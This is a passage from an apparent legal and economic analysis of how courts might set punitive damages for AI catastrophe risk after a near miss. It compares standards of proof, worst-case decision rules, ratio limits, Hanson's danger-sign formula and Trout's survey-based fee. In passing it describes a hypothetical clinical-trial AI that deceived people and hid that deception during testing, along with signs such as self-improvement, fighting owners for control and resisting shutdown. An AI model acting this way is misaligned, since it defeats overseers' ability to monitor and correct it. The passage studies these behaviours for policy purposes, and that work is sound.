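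Rex argued on appeal that the patent must have been worth something, so damages could not be zero. Stoll (2025), in *Rex Medical, L.P. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, upheld the $1 award because the jury had no evidence for dividing up the licence fee. Under *Story Parchment*, a jury may estimate the amount of a proven loss loosely, but it must base the estimate on evidence.

Estimates of AI risk present the same difficulty on a larger scale. If an expert can't explain how much of the risk from all AI comes from one clinical-trial system, a judge following *Rex Medical* could exclude the estimate even while accepting that the system created some risk.

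Excluding experts would hurt the plaintiffs more than the developer, because the plaintiffs have to prove the amount. If the judge excluded all five experts and the plaintiffs had no other evidence of p, the punitive award would be zero, even though every expert thought there was a risk. If the judge excluded only the two experts with the highest estimates, the mean award would fall from $12.4 billion to $740 million. The low estimates could be just as poorly supported, but a developer whose experts were all excluded would not automatically lose.

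### Adding up the tested pathways

The evidence most likely to satisfy Rule 702 would come from tests of the system itself. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil names Model Evaluation & Threat Research and Apollo Research for the pathway tests he proposes. Both organizations test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A court that wanted to charge only for proven risk could award the sum of the expected harms found in the pathway tests, which Weil treats as a lower bound on N.

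The sum is a lower bound only if none of the estimates is too high and no catastrophe is counted twice. Suppose testers find a 0.1 percent chance that a system would help a criminal start a pandemic, and a 0.1 percent chance that it would give dangerous biological instructions to someone who had deceived it. If half of the second risk comes from pandemics already counted in the first, the combined chance is 0.15 percent, not 0.2 percent. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, adding the two would overstate N by $500 million.

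Tests can also overstate the risk from a single pathway. Testers may switch off safeguards, give the system unusually strong reasons to misbehave, or try hundreds of prompts until one works. These are good ways to discover what could go wrong, but they don't show how often it would go wrong in ordinary use. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the system is capable of a certain attack, and a 2 percent chance that it would attempt the attack if capable. Multiplying these gives 0.2 percent and an award of $2 billion. If the test left out human defences that would stop nine attempts in ten, the correct figures are 0.02 percent and $200 million.

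The opposite error, underestimating the risk, is less of a problem because the sum would still be a lower bound. Testers might make this error if a system that hides its deception, as the one in the clinical trial did, also behaves well during a test.

Rare behaviour is difficult to prove even with honest tests. If a system attempts something dangerous in two of 1,000 independent trials, the observed rate is 0.2 percent, but testers can be 75 percent confident only that the true rate is at least about 0.1 percent. If it makes no attempt in 1,000 trials, they haven't proved any rate above zero, yet they can't rule out a rate of 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If that system was certainly capable of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the award would be zero even though the expected harm could be as much as $3 billion.

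Weil would also let evaluators consider a system's wider tendencies, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems. These may be good reasons to worry, but no one can reliably convert them into a probability, so a court that insisted on proof would probably leave them out of the calculation. Weil would sensibly let the near miss guide which pathways to test, but a court would still have to ask whether the developer should have known to test them beforehand.

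### Predictability and lost deterrence

Requiring proof makes the award much less sensitive to the most alarming testimony. The table compares the award at 75 percent confidence with the mean, assuming that exactly 75 percent is enough.

| Change in the testimony | Award at 75% confidence | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $12.4 billion |
| The highest estimate is 10% instead of 5% | $200 million | $22.4 billion |
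| The expert with the highest estimate withdraws | $200 million | $3.1 billion |
| A sixth expert says 5% | $200 million | $18.7 billion |
| A sixth expert says 0.002% | $20 million | $10.4 billion |

The last row shows that the developer would have more influence than the plaintiffs. It could cut the award to a tenth of its size by calling one more optimistic expert, while the plaintiffs would need three more experts at 5 percent to raise the award to $2 billion. To prevent this, a court could appoint its own experts or refuse to give witnesses more weight for agreeing with each other.

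Awarding only what is proved greatly weakens deterrence. If the middle expert is right, the developer created $2 billion of expected harm but pays only $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the precaution would prevent four times that much expected harm. The developer would also have most reason to fix the dangers that testers can measure, and little reason to deal with the rest. Chiang proposes penalizing a developer for failing to produce evidence it could have produced cheaply. This would help with dangers the developer had failed to test for, but not with those that nobody knows how to test for.

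A 75 percent standard treats each dollar of overcharging as three times as bad as a dollar of undercharging. That is defensible if the award is a punishment, because under the ordinary standard a developer that created only a 0.002 percent risk would pay 100 times what it owed and also be branded reckless. It is much harder to defend if the award is meant to charge the developer for the risk it created, as Weil intends. The people exposed to an uninsurable catastrophe could never collect the shortfall later, so each dollar of undercharging leaves them bearing a risk the developer has not paid for. For Weil's purpose, the higher standard seems too protective of the developer.

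## Guarding against the worst plausible case

Charging only for proven risk protects the developer when experts disagree. A court could instead protect the people exposed to the risk by choosing an award that works tolerably well whichever expert turns out to be right. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that could guide this choice without relying on a single probability. In the test case, these rules lead to awards between $1 billion and $50 billion, depending on how the court measures its mistakes.

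### Choosing without a probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished known risks from deep uncertainty in 1921. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years' time as an example of such uncertainty, writing, "We simply do not know." Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) adds a category in between, bounded uncertainty, in which people know the range a probability lies in but nothing about where in the range it falls. The test case fits this description if the court trusts that one of the five experts is right, because it then knows only that p is between 0.002 and 5 percent.

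Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, thought we could treat people as if they gave every event a probability, because we can infer one from their choices. On this view, a jury that charged for a 5 percent risk would believe that p was 5 percent. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face odds that nobody knows.

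In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a set of choices that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", each time picking the bet whose odds they know. But the first choice makes sense only if they think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they think there are more than 30.

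Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, treats it as a reasonable doubt about one's own estimates, which people would want to keep even after noticing it. If he is right, a court could rationally share that doubt.

### Worst cost and largest regret

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that accounts for Ellsberg's choices. Under their maxmin expected utility, the value of an action a is

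V(a) = min over p in P of E_p[u(a)]

where P is the set of probabilities the decision maker takes seriously, and E_p[u(a)] is the action's expected utility if p is the right one. The decision maker works out the expected utility for each p, keeps the lowest, and picks the action whose lowest figure is highest. In the urn, a $100 bet on red is worth $33 whatever the mix, while a bet on black is worth nothing if there are no black balls.

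An older rule, maximin, compares only the worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities. It doesn't help in setting an award, because a catastrophe is the worst outcome of a deployment whether its probability is 0.002 or 5 percent.

Suppose that, in the test case, a precaution costing c would halve the risk. The highest expected cost would then fall from $50 billion to $25 billion plus c, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, the precaution is worthwhile if c is less than $25 billion. A developer that expected to pay $50 billion in damages without the precaution and $25 billion with it would make the same choice. A court following the rule should therefore base damages on the highest estimate.

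A milder version gives some weight to the best case as well:

V(a) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

α measures pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the award is $50 billion, and at α = 0.5 it is about $25 billion. An α of only 0.04 gives $2 billion, the same as the middle expert's estimate. A court could not determine α from evidence about AI, because α describes the court's own caution.

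Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, which compares each action with the best one available:

R(a, p) = C(a, p) − min over b of C(b, p)

C(a, p) is the expected cost of action a if p is right, and R is the regret, the extra cost of choosing a instead of the best alternative b. The decision maker picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the most worried expert is right, the regret from skipping the precaution is $25 billion minus c. If the least worried expert is right, the precaution prevents only $10 million of expected harm, so the regret from buying it is nearly c. The two regrets are equal when c is about $12.5 billion, so the decision maker buys the precaution if it costs less than that. A developer facing an award of about $25 billion would do the same.

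The same figure comes from minimizing the largest possible dollar error, because $25 billion is halfway between the lowest and highest awards. A court might instead minimize the largest error as a ratio. It would then multiply the lowest award by the highest and take the square root:

√($20 million × $50 billion) = $1 billion.

| What the court does | Award | If the right award is $20 million | If the right award is $50 billion |
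|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for the highest estimate | $50 billion | 2,500 times too high | Correct |
| Minimizes the largest dollar error | $25 billion | 1,250 times too high | Half what it should be |
| Minimizes the largest ratio | $1 billion | 50 times too high | A fiftieth of what it should be |

Ratios have some appeal if the award is a punishment, since paying 1,250 times too much seems far more unjust than paying half the right amount. Dollars are the better measure for deterrence. A developer facing a $1 billion award would refuse to spend $600 million to halve the risk, even though doing so would prevent $25 billion of expected harm by the highest estimate.

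The court can also treat overcharging as three times as bad as undercharging, as a 75 percent standard of proof does. Minimax regret then gives $12.5 billion, compared with $200 million under that standard of proof. The results differ because minimax regret depends only on the lowest and highest estimates, whereas the standard of proof depends on how many experts support each estimate.

A court could instead treat every possibility as equally likely, an old idea called the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, because a lack of information is no reason to think the chances are equal. The award would also depend on which possibilities the court treated as equally likely. It would be the mean award of $12.4 billion if the five experts were equally likely to be right, $25 billion if every value of p between 0.002 and 5 percent were equally likely, and $6.4 billion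 if every value of p's logarithm in that range were equally likely.

### One extreme witness

A court that guards against the worst plausible case ignores how many experts hold a view, so a party cannot manipulate the award by calling more witnesses who agree with one already heard. But a single witness whose estimate falls outside the range already heard can change the award greatly.

| Change in the testimony | Highest estimate | Smallest dollar error | Smallest ratio |
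|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $25 billion | $1 billion |
| A sixth expert also says 5% | $50 billion | $25 billion | $1 billion |
| The highest estimate is 10% instead of 5% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $1.4 billion |
| The expert with the highest estimate withdraws | $10 billion | $5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| The expert with the lowest estimate withdraws | $50 billion | $25.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
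| The lowest estimate is zero | $50 billion | $25 billion | No answer |

Plaintiffs would have a strong incentive to find the admissible witness with the highest estimate of p. A witness who put p at 50 percent would raise the highest award to $500 billion, even if the other five thought the estimate absurd. Plaintiffs could use the same tactic with the dollar value of the catastrophe. If one credible witness put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, and the court valued extinction at $80 quadrillion, the award would be $4 quadrillion.

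The usual reply is that only plausible estimates should count. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses at length, would apply maximin only to threats that are in some sense realistic. Rule 702 would probably keep out a witness who made up a number. It would be less likely to exclude a serious researcher whose figure is merely high, and excluding the 5 percent witness alone would cut the highest award by $40 billion. Sunstein also points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is already judging its probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

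The rule can also overcharge developers as a group when courts apply it one case at a time. Suppose one expert puts p at 5 percent for system A and 0.02 percent for system B, and another expert says the reverse. If courts charge each developer based on the highest estimate, the two developers pay $100 billion in total, but neither expert thinks the two systems together create more than $50.2 billion of expected harm. Across hundreds of systems, developers could pay far more in total than even the most worried expert thinks they owe.

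### When maximin makes sense

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but names four conditions under which it is attractive: the worst case is very bad and fairly likely; it is unlikely but so bad that its expected cost is still high; the probabilities have fat tails, so that a disastrous outcome is likelier than a merely bad one; or regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same precautions under the first two conditions, so maximin makes a difference mainly under the last two.

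Even when the worst case is plausible, the argument for caution depends heavily on what the chooser must give up. The political philosopher John Rawls defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for cases with three features: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, almost anyone would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of a bullet.

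AI clearly has the third feature, and at least partly the first. The second is doubtful, because many people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine and incomes. Sunstein does not think that settles the matter. Regulators can still ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often give rough answers to both questions, even with no idea of the probabilities.

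Some economists argue that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection when nobody knows the probabilities, because the chooser can't be overreacting to a chance known to be small. He concedes that the objection has more force when the probability is known to lie within a range of small values. The test case is closer to that situation than to complete ignorance, because every expert puts p at 5 percent or less.

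The precautionary principle, a rule of environmental policy, raises similar problems, though they depend largely on the version. In its weak form, a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to act. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The weak form rules out, for example, the American nuclear regulator's decision to leave terrorist attacks out of its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk (Farber 2011, *Uncertainty*). Under the weak form, a court in a near-miss case should not award zero merely because experts disagree about p, but the principle doesn't help the court choose between $20 million and $50 billion.

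The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A developer would have to prove its system safe or pay damages based on the highest estimate of the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including regulating and doing nothing, so a principle that forbids unproven risks would forbid every option.

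### Worst cases on both sides

The same objection applies to a $50 billion award. Suppose the clinical-trial system would produce $30 billion in benefits, mostly for patients, and the developer would collect $6 billion of that. If the middle expert is right, deployment causes $2 billion in expected harm and leaves society $28 billion better off. But a developer that expected to pay $50 billion would not deploy it. Keeping the system off the market saves society $20 billion if the most worried expert is right.

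Under maxmin, the system should stay off the market, because the worst expected result of deploying it is a $20 billion loss and not deploying it yields zero. Under minimax regret, it should be deployed, because the largest regret from deploying is $20 billion, compared with almost $30 billion from not deploying. But an award of $25 billion, the figure that minimax regret gave for precautions, would still deter a developer that collects only $6 billion from deploying the system. A court that wanted the system on the market would have to consider benefits that the developer never receives.

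Those benefits may be as uncertain as the harm. Sunstein calls very large, very uncertain gains "miracles" and describes them as a mirror image of worst cases. If one credible expert gave the system a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, the expected benefit would be about $70 billion, valuing each life at $10 million. The worst case from withholding the system would then be worse than the worst case from deploying it, so maxmin would favour deployment.

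Supporters of a high award can answer that it is a price rather than a ban. A developer can pay for precautions or wait for better evidence, and most of the benefits will still arrive, but later. If the $30 billion were spread evenly over ten years, a six-month delay would cost about $1.5 billion, far less than the $25 billion that halving the highest risk would save. Extinction, unlike a delay, can't be undone. This is a good answer if six months of work would reduce the risk or settle the dispute about p. But the forecasting projects described earlier give little reason to expect the experts to agree that quickly, and renewing the delay every six months would eventually have the same effect as a ban.

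### How developers respond to unknown odds

Developers also have to decide without knowing the odds of a catastrophe, and how they react to that uncertainty affects how large an award needs to be. *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum, 2007) considers accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The injurer estimates the accident's probability but does not fully trust the estimate. This ambiguity makes a pessimistic injurer take more care and an optimistic one take less, so neither strict liability nor negligence generally produces the right amount of care.

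Chakravarty and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extend the model to accidents that victims can also help prevent. An injurer under strict liability behaves as if the probability of an accident were

δα + (1 − δ)π

where π is the injurer's estimate, δ is how much the injurer distrusts it, and α is pessimism, from 0 to 1. Take a harm with a 1 percent chance and a completely pessimistic injurer whose distrust is also 1 percent. The injurer acts as if the chance were about 2 percent, and damages of only half the harm would be enough to produce the right care. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the same injurer would act as if it were 11 times as high.

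This favours lower damages for pessimistic developers, particularly when accidents are rare. It also means a court and a developer could both allow for the worst case. If the middle expert is right, an award based on the highest estimate is 25 times too large. A pessimistic developer that thought the near miss had a 1 percent chance would double that and take precautions as if the risk were 50 times its real size. Chakravarty and Kelsey warn that excessive care can lead firms to abandon useful projects.

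Higher damages are needed to deter developers who are optimistic about uncertain risks. Chakravarty and Kelsey report that although most people avoid unknown odds in experiments, a minority seek them out, most often when the choice involves losses or very unlikely events. An AI catastrophe would be both a loss and very unlikely. The developers that deploy a dangerous system are also, presumably, the ones least worried about it.

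Both papers suggest that negligence works better than strict liability under ambiguity. Under negligence, a developer can escape liability by meeting a fixed standard, so it only has to decide whether to meet it, and a moderate misjudgment of the odds doesn't change that decision. In one of Chakravarty and Kelsey's examples, with a 25 percent chance of an accident, even a completely optimistic injurer meets the standard unless distrust exceeds 94 percent. *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* (Mondello, 2013) reaches a less favourable result when the cost of a major accident is ambiguous instead of its probability. If the court and the regulator agree, both liability rules produce the same level of care, which is never the best level.

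Courts cannot observe some dangerous choices, so no standard of care can cover them. Chakravarty and Kelsey propose adding punitive damages to negligence to deter these choices. An injurer who took the required care pays nothing if the loss is below some threshold, but pays the whole loss plus a fine if the loss is above it. If both sides are ambiguity-averse, the injurer gives extra weight to the fine and avoids the hidden danger, while the victim gives extra weight to going uncompensated and so also takes care. The right fine depends on how ambiguity-averse the injurer is, which a court would struggle to measure, but even a fine that is too small is better than none.

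This supports punitive damages, but hardly Weil's version. Chakravarty and Kelsey's fine applies after an unusually large loss. Weil's award applies after a near miss, when the loss is small, because nobody could collect after a large one. The threat of a fine works because the injurer expects to be able to pay it, but a developer with $5 billion has no more to fear from a $50 billion award than from a $10 billion one.

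Franzoni's 2015 paper treats the discomfort of unknown odds as a real burden that the law should place on whoever bears it most easily. In his model, discomfort rises with the square of the loss, so sharing a loss causes less total discomfort than leaving it all with one party. If an injurer who owes $100 pays only $90, the injurer's discomfort falls by 19 percent, while a victim with the same attitudes takes on just 1 percent of the original discomfort. Optimal damages under strict liability are therefore somewhat below the harm, unless the injurer is indifferent to uncertainty. But Franzoni assumes that the injurer always pays what it owes, and notes that his model leaves out the usual reason for punitive damages, so his result is weak evidence against charging a judgment-proof developer more.

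*Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (Franzoni 2017) compares strict liability with negligence when both the injurer and the victim dislike uncertainty. Strict liability is better if the injurer dislikes uncertainty less than the victim and can estimate the probability of harm more precisely, which seems to describe an AI company and a patient. Negligence is better if the harm falls on very many people, because each of them bears only a little of the uncertainty. An AI catastrophe could fall on everyone, but this reasoning fits small losses to many people much better than it fits many deaths, because losing one's life is no smaller a loss when eight billion others are in the same position.

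In those papers the two sides agree on the average probability, but the experts in the test case do not. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, drops both that assumption and the aversion to uncertainty. If the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, the best rule is strict liability with damages greater than the harm. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an injury at 0.1 percent and a patient puts it at 1 percent. Promising the patient an extra dollar of damages costs the developer a tenth of a cent, by its own estimate, and is worth one cent to the patient. If the developer thinks harm is more likely than the patient does, negligence is the better rule.

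Such an agreement resembles a bet, in which both sides expect to gain only because one of them is wrong. Franzoni therefore also checks whether any single belief could justify the agreement for both sides. Moderately high damages usually pass this check, but very high ones may fail, because they can lead to more spending on precautions than even the belief most favourable to those precautions would justify. In the test case, a developer that expected to pay more than $50 billion could spend so much that the extra precautions cost more than the harm they prevented, whichever of the five experts was right.

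## Declining to price the catastrophe

All the rules considered so far require a court to quantify p, directly or through a range. Some lawyers and economists would prefer that it didn't. A court could instead ignore the risk of catastrophe, cap the award, apply a fixed formula, let someone outside the courtroom set the price, or ask a question that needs less precision than an estimate of p.

One way to compare these options is by what a developer gains from making its own system safer. Suppose the developer in the test case cuts p from 0.2 to 0.1 percent without preventing any of the patients' injuries. Under Weil's formula, the developer saves $1 billion. As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* points out, the formula rewards a lower risk of catastrophe even if ordinary harm stays the same.

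### Leaving the risk out

A court that ignores the risk of catastrophe orders the developer to pay only $10 million in compensation, unless the developer behaved badly enough for ordinary punitive damages. This is close to current law. A commenter on *Foom Liability*, a LessWrong post about Robin Hanson's proposal, defends this approach, arguing that liability is for harms, not risks, and that a government that dislikes a risky activity should simply prevent it.

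The price of the risk is then zero, and halving p saves the developer nothing.

Ramakrishnan gives a stronger reason for caution about large awards. A developer that tests its system and records the dangers also creates evidence that it knew about them, which can expose it to punitive damages. The prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages developers from investigating risks that few others could find, and a possible award of $2 billion would presumably discourage them more. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make developers investigate and reduce these risks before anyone is hurt. A court could leave the risk of catastrophe to such a regulator if one existed, but without one, a court that declines to price the risk leaves the developer paying nothing for it.

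### Limits on the ratio

The U.S. Constitution's Due Process Clause prevents states from imposing "grossly excessive" punitive damages. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), a doctor had bought a new car without being told that BMW had repainted it. The jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, or about $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold nationwide. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award because the jury had counted sales in other states, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that $2 million was still grossly excessive.

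The justices reasoned that a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, and gave three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to actual harm, and the fines for comparable misconduct. In this case, the ratio was 500 to 1 and Alabama's fine was $2,000. The justices declined to set a mathematical limit.

The Court also remarked that BMW's policy had not threatened any buyer with further harm, which implies that such a threat could justify a higher ratio. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it had let $10 million in punitive damages stand on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme over oil and gas royalties could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. This is some of the best support in the Court's decisions for awarding punitive damages after a near miss.

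Later cases are less helpful to Weil. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), reprinted in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, the justices rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that also faced $1 million in compensation. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a critical essay on the case, quotes them as saying that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" to a significant degree will be constitutional. They added that four to one might be close to the limit, and that one to one might be the limit if the compensation was already substantial.

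According to the Cato Institute's *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* (2003), Utah's highest court had defended the award by citing testimony that State Farm's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Economists of law would normally multiply damages by 50,000 to compensate, which would have supported an award of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Weil's reasoning is similar to the Utah court's, because he also charges the defendant in court for harm that no court could otherwise reach.

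The most direct obstacle is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court barred juries from punishing defendants for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. A jury may consider potential harm when it judges whether an award is reasonable, but according to JD Supra, only potential harm to the plaintiff counts.

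That rule would eliminate almost all of a near-miss award. A $1 trillion catastrophe costs $125 per person when divided among eight billion people, so a 0.2 percent chance of it costs each patient 25 cents, or $25 for all hundred. Even if the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.2 percent chance of it would cost each patient $20,000 at $10 million per life. The total for the hundred patients would be $2 million, a fifth of their compensation.

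The limits are not absolute. Oregon's highest court upheld the widow's award again, this time on state-law grounds, and in 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal. That left in place punitive damages nearly 100 times the compensatory damages.

*Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) set the strictest ratio. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court halved. The Supreme Court reduced the award to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. It applied federal maritime law, not the Constitution, so the decision doesn't bind state courts in ordinary tort cases. But the Court's main complaint was that punitive awards were unpredictable, and McMichael and Viscusi (2022) argue that its constitutional cases also require predictability. A jury free to choose any amount between $20 million and $50 billion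 would have trouble meeting that requirement.

The table applies these ratios to the test case. The last column gives the value of p above which the limit stops the award from rising.

| Ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Largest award | Limit takes effect above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, from *Exxon* | $10 million | 0.001% |
| 4 to 1, from *State Farm* | $40 million | 0.004% |
| 9 to 1, the highest single-digit ratio | $90 million | 0.009% |
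| 200 to 1, Weil's example | $2 billion | 0.2% |

Under a 9 to 1 limit, the developer pays $90 million whichever of the four higher estimates the jury accepts. This largely ends the argument about p, but it also removes the reward for lowering it. A developer that reduced p 250-fold, from 5 percent to 0.02 percent, would owe the same amount.

The limit gives the developer a strong reason to prevent the patients' injuries. Each dollar of injury it avoids saves it a dollar of compensation and nine dollars of punitive damages. But if it prevents them with something like a clearer dosage table, the catastrophe is as likely as before, and a court may never see the warning.

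Calandrillo (2012), writing from a law and economics standpoint, considers the Court's limit arbitrary and sees no good reason to reserve punitive damages for morally reprehensible conduct. Many states add their own caps, though *Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages* reports that these often have exceptions. A legislature could repeal its state's cap, but the Due Process Clause would still apply. It could improve a near-miss award's chances of being upheld by publishing the calculation in advance and setting a large fine for the same conduct, which would address fair notice and the third guidepost. The ratio and the rule against punishing harm to outsiders would remain obstacles.

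### A formula written in advance

Robin Hanson's proposal would give a jury something easier to determine than p. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he is less worried than some people about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. But he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of that risk, including his own. He looks for a rule that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little harm if it is low.

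His formula, with some letters changed to avoid confusion with M and N, is

D = (B + H) × F^k

where D is the damages owed, H is the harm to the victims, and B and F are fixed numbers, with B above zero and F above one. The exponent k counts how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
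- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

B ensures that a frightening incident with hardly any victims still carries a penalty. The LessWrong post imagines an AI that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, without clear harm to anyone innocent. Its author finds any specific penalty for this rather arbitrary, but guesses $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. If six signs were present, a B of $250,000 and an F of 5.8 would produce a penalty of about $9.5 billion.

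With the same values, the clinical trial gives these results:

| Signs the jury finds | Total damages |
|---|---|
| 2 | $345 million |
| 3 | $2 billion |
| 4 | $11.6 billion |

The system clearly acted as an agent and deceived people. It is debatable whether it had a wide scope of tasks and whether its owners monitored it negligently, and the answer to each question changes the damages nearly sixfold. The total would also more than triple if the patients sued separately, because B would enter the calculation a hundred times instead of once.

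Weil told AXRP that Hanson meant his formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that it would do so less than it seems to. Several signs are matters of degree, so a jury would have to decide how to treat a system that was only partly self-improving. He also saw no good reason to weight all the signs equally. But he accepted that a legislature could write a formula into a statute and amend it later. He thought a formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate would be very useful, though he didn't believe the technical knowledge for one existed yet.

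Hanson's rule rewards developers for only some safety improvements. A developer that eliminated deception from the clinical-trial system would reduce three signs to two and save about $1.65 billion, but halving p in a way the list doesn't mention, perhaps by making the system easier to shut down, would save it nothing. Choosing F also puts a price on the risk. A legislature that set F at 5.8 would charge about as much for three signs as Weil charges for a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and it would need some view of p to know whether 5.8 was too high.

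### A fee set by a survey

Cristian Trout would charge developers before anything goes wrong, rather than have juries estimate the risk afterward. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, he objects that court estimates would be "ad hoc", vary widely and leave out available information. The signal to developers would be so noisy that they might prefer to invest in lawyers instead of safety. He also doubts that courts could easily find small harms that reliably accompany the large risk.

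Under his scheme, anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. For a disaster with estimated damage of $1 trillion and a probability of 0.2 percent, the fee would be $2 billion, whether or not a near miss ever happened. A fee isn't a punishment, so the ratio limits on punitive damages wouldn't apply.

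Experts might not answer honestly, and nobody can pay them for accuracy if the event may never occur. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer then earns

log(share of experts who gave it ÷ share the experts predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of their predictions. Answers that turn out to be surprisingly common earn the most. A second part of the score rewards good predictions.

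To see why this favours honesty, suppose that each expert has privately either seen signs of danger in large models or seen none. Beforehand, it is equally likely that 60 percent or 20 percent of experts have seen them. An expert who has seen signs takes this as evidence for the higher figure, and expects half of the others to have seen them as well. An expert who has seen none expects only a third. Someone who has seen signs should therefore expect "danger" to be more common than the whole group predicts. If there are many experts and the others are honest, the expected scores are:

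| What the expert has seen | Score for answering "danger" | Score for answering "no danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No signs | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth. A developer also has a reason to lie, because a low estimate reduces its fee. Trout would outweigh that incentive with much larger rewards, or ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. He would also ensure most respondents were independent, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. He says the method needs more testing.

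Even if it makes experts honest, they can still be wrong. If all five experts in the test case were sincere, the agency would still have to choose between the median, which gives a fee of $2 billion, and the mean, which gives $12.4 billion. It would also have to choose whom to survey. But the agency would make these choices once, in public, and developers would know the fee before they started training.

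Trout leaves unsettled whether a safer developer would pay a lower fee. He criticizes the fees the United States charged nuclear plants, which depended only on maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to take more care in other ways. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same effective compute would then pay the same fee, even if one was more careful.

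Suppose ten developers each create a 0.2 percent risk, and one of them halves its own. The average falls to 0.19 percent, so at the next survey that developer's fee drops by $100 million, although it has prevented $1 billion of expected harm. The other nine also save $100 million each without reducing their own risk. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would lower the careful developer's fee by the full $1 billion, but to set them the experts would need to know how dangerous each company's system was.

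Weil makes a related objection to taxing AI in advance. He used to campaign for a carbon tax, which works because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. AI systems of the same size can be much more or less dangerous than each other, and he thinks it's easier to judge how dangerous a system is after it has failed. If a government could measure the danger accurately beforehand, he adds, it could simply decide which systems to allow.

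### Asking how large the risk would have to be

Break-even analysis starts from a cost and works out how large p would have to be to justify it. American agencies use it when they can't estimate a rule's benefits, for example in rules against terrorism, where nobody knows the chance of an attack. If a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk, the break-even probability is

p* = C / (r × M)

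The table applies this to precautions that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even p | Experts whose estimate is higher |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.001% | 5 of 5 |
| $50 million | 0.01% | 4 of 5 |
| $500 million | 0.1% | 3 of 5 |
| $2 billion | 0.4% | 2 of 5 |
| $20 billion | 4% | 1 of 5 |

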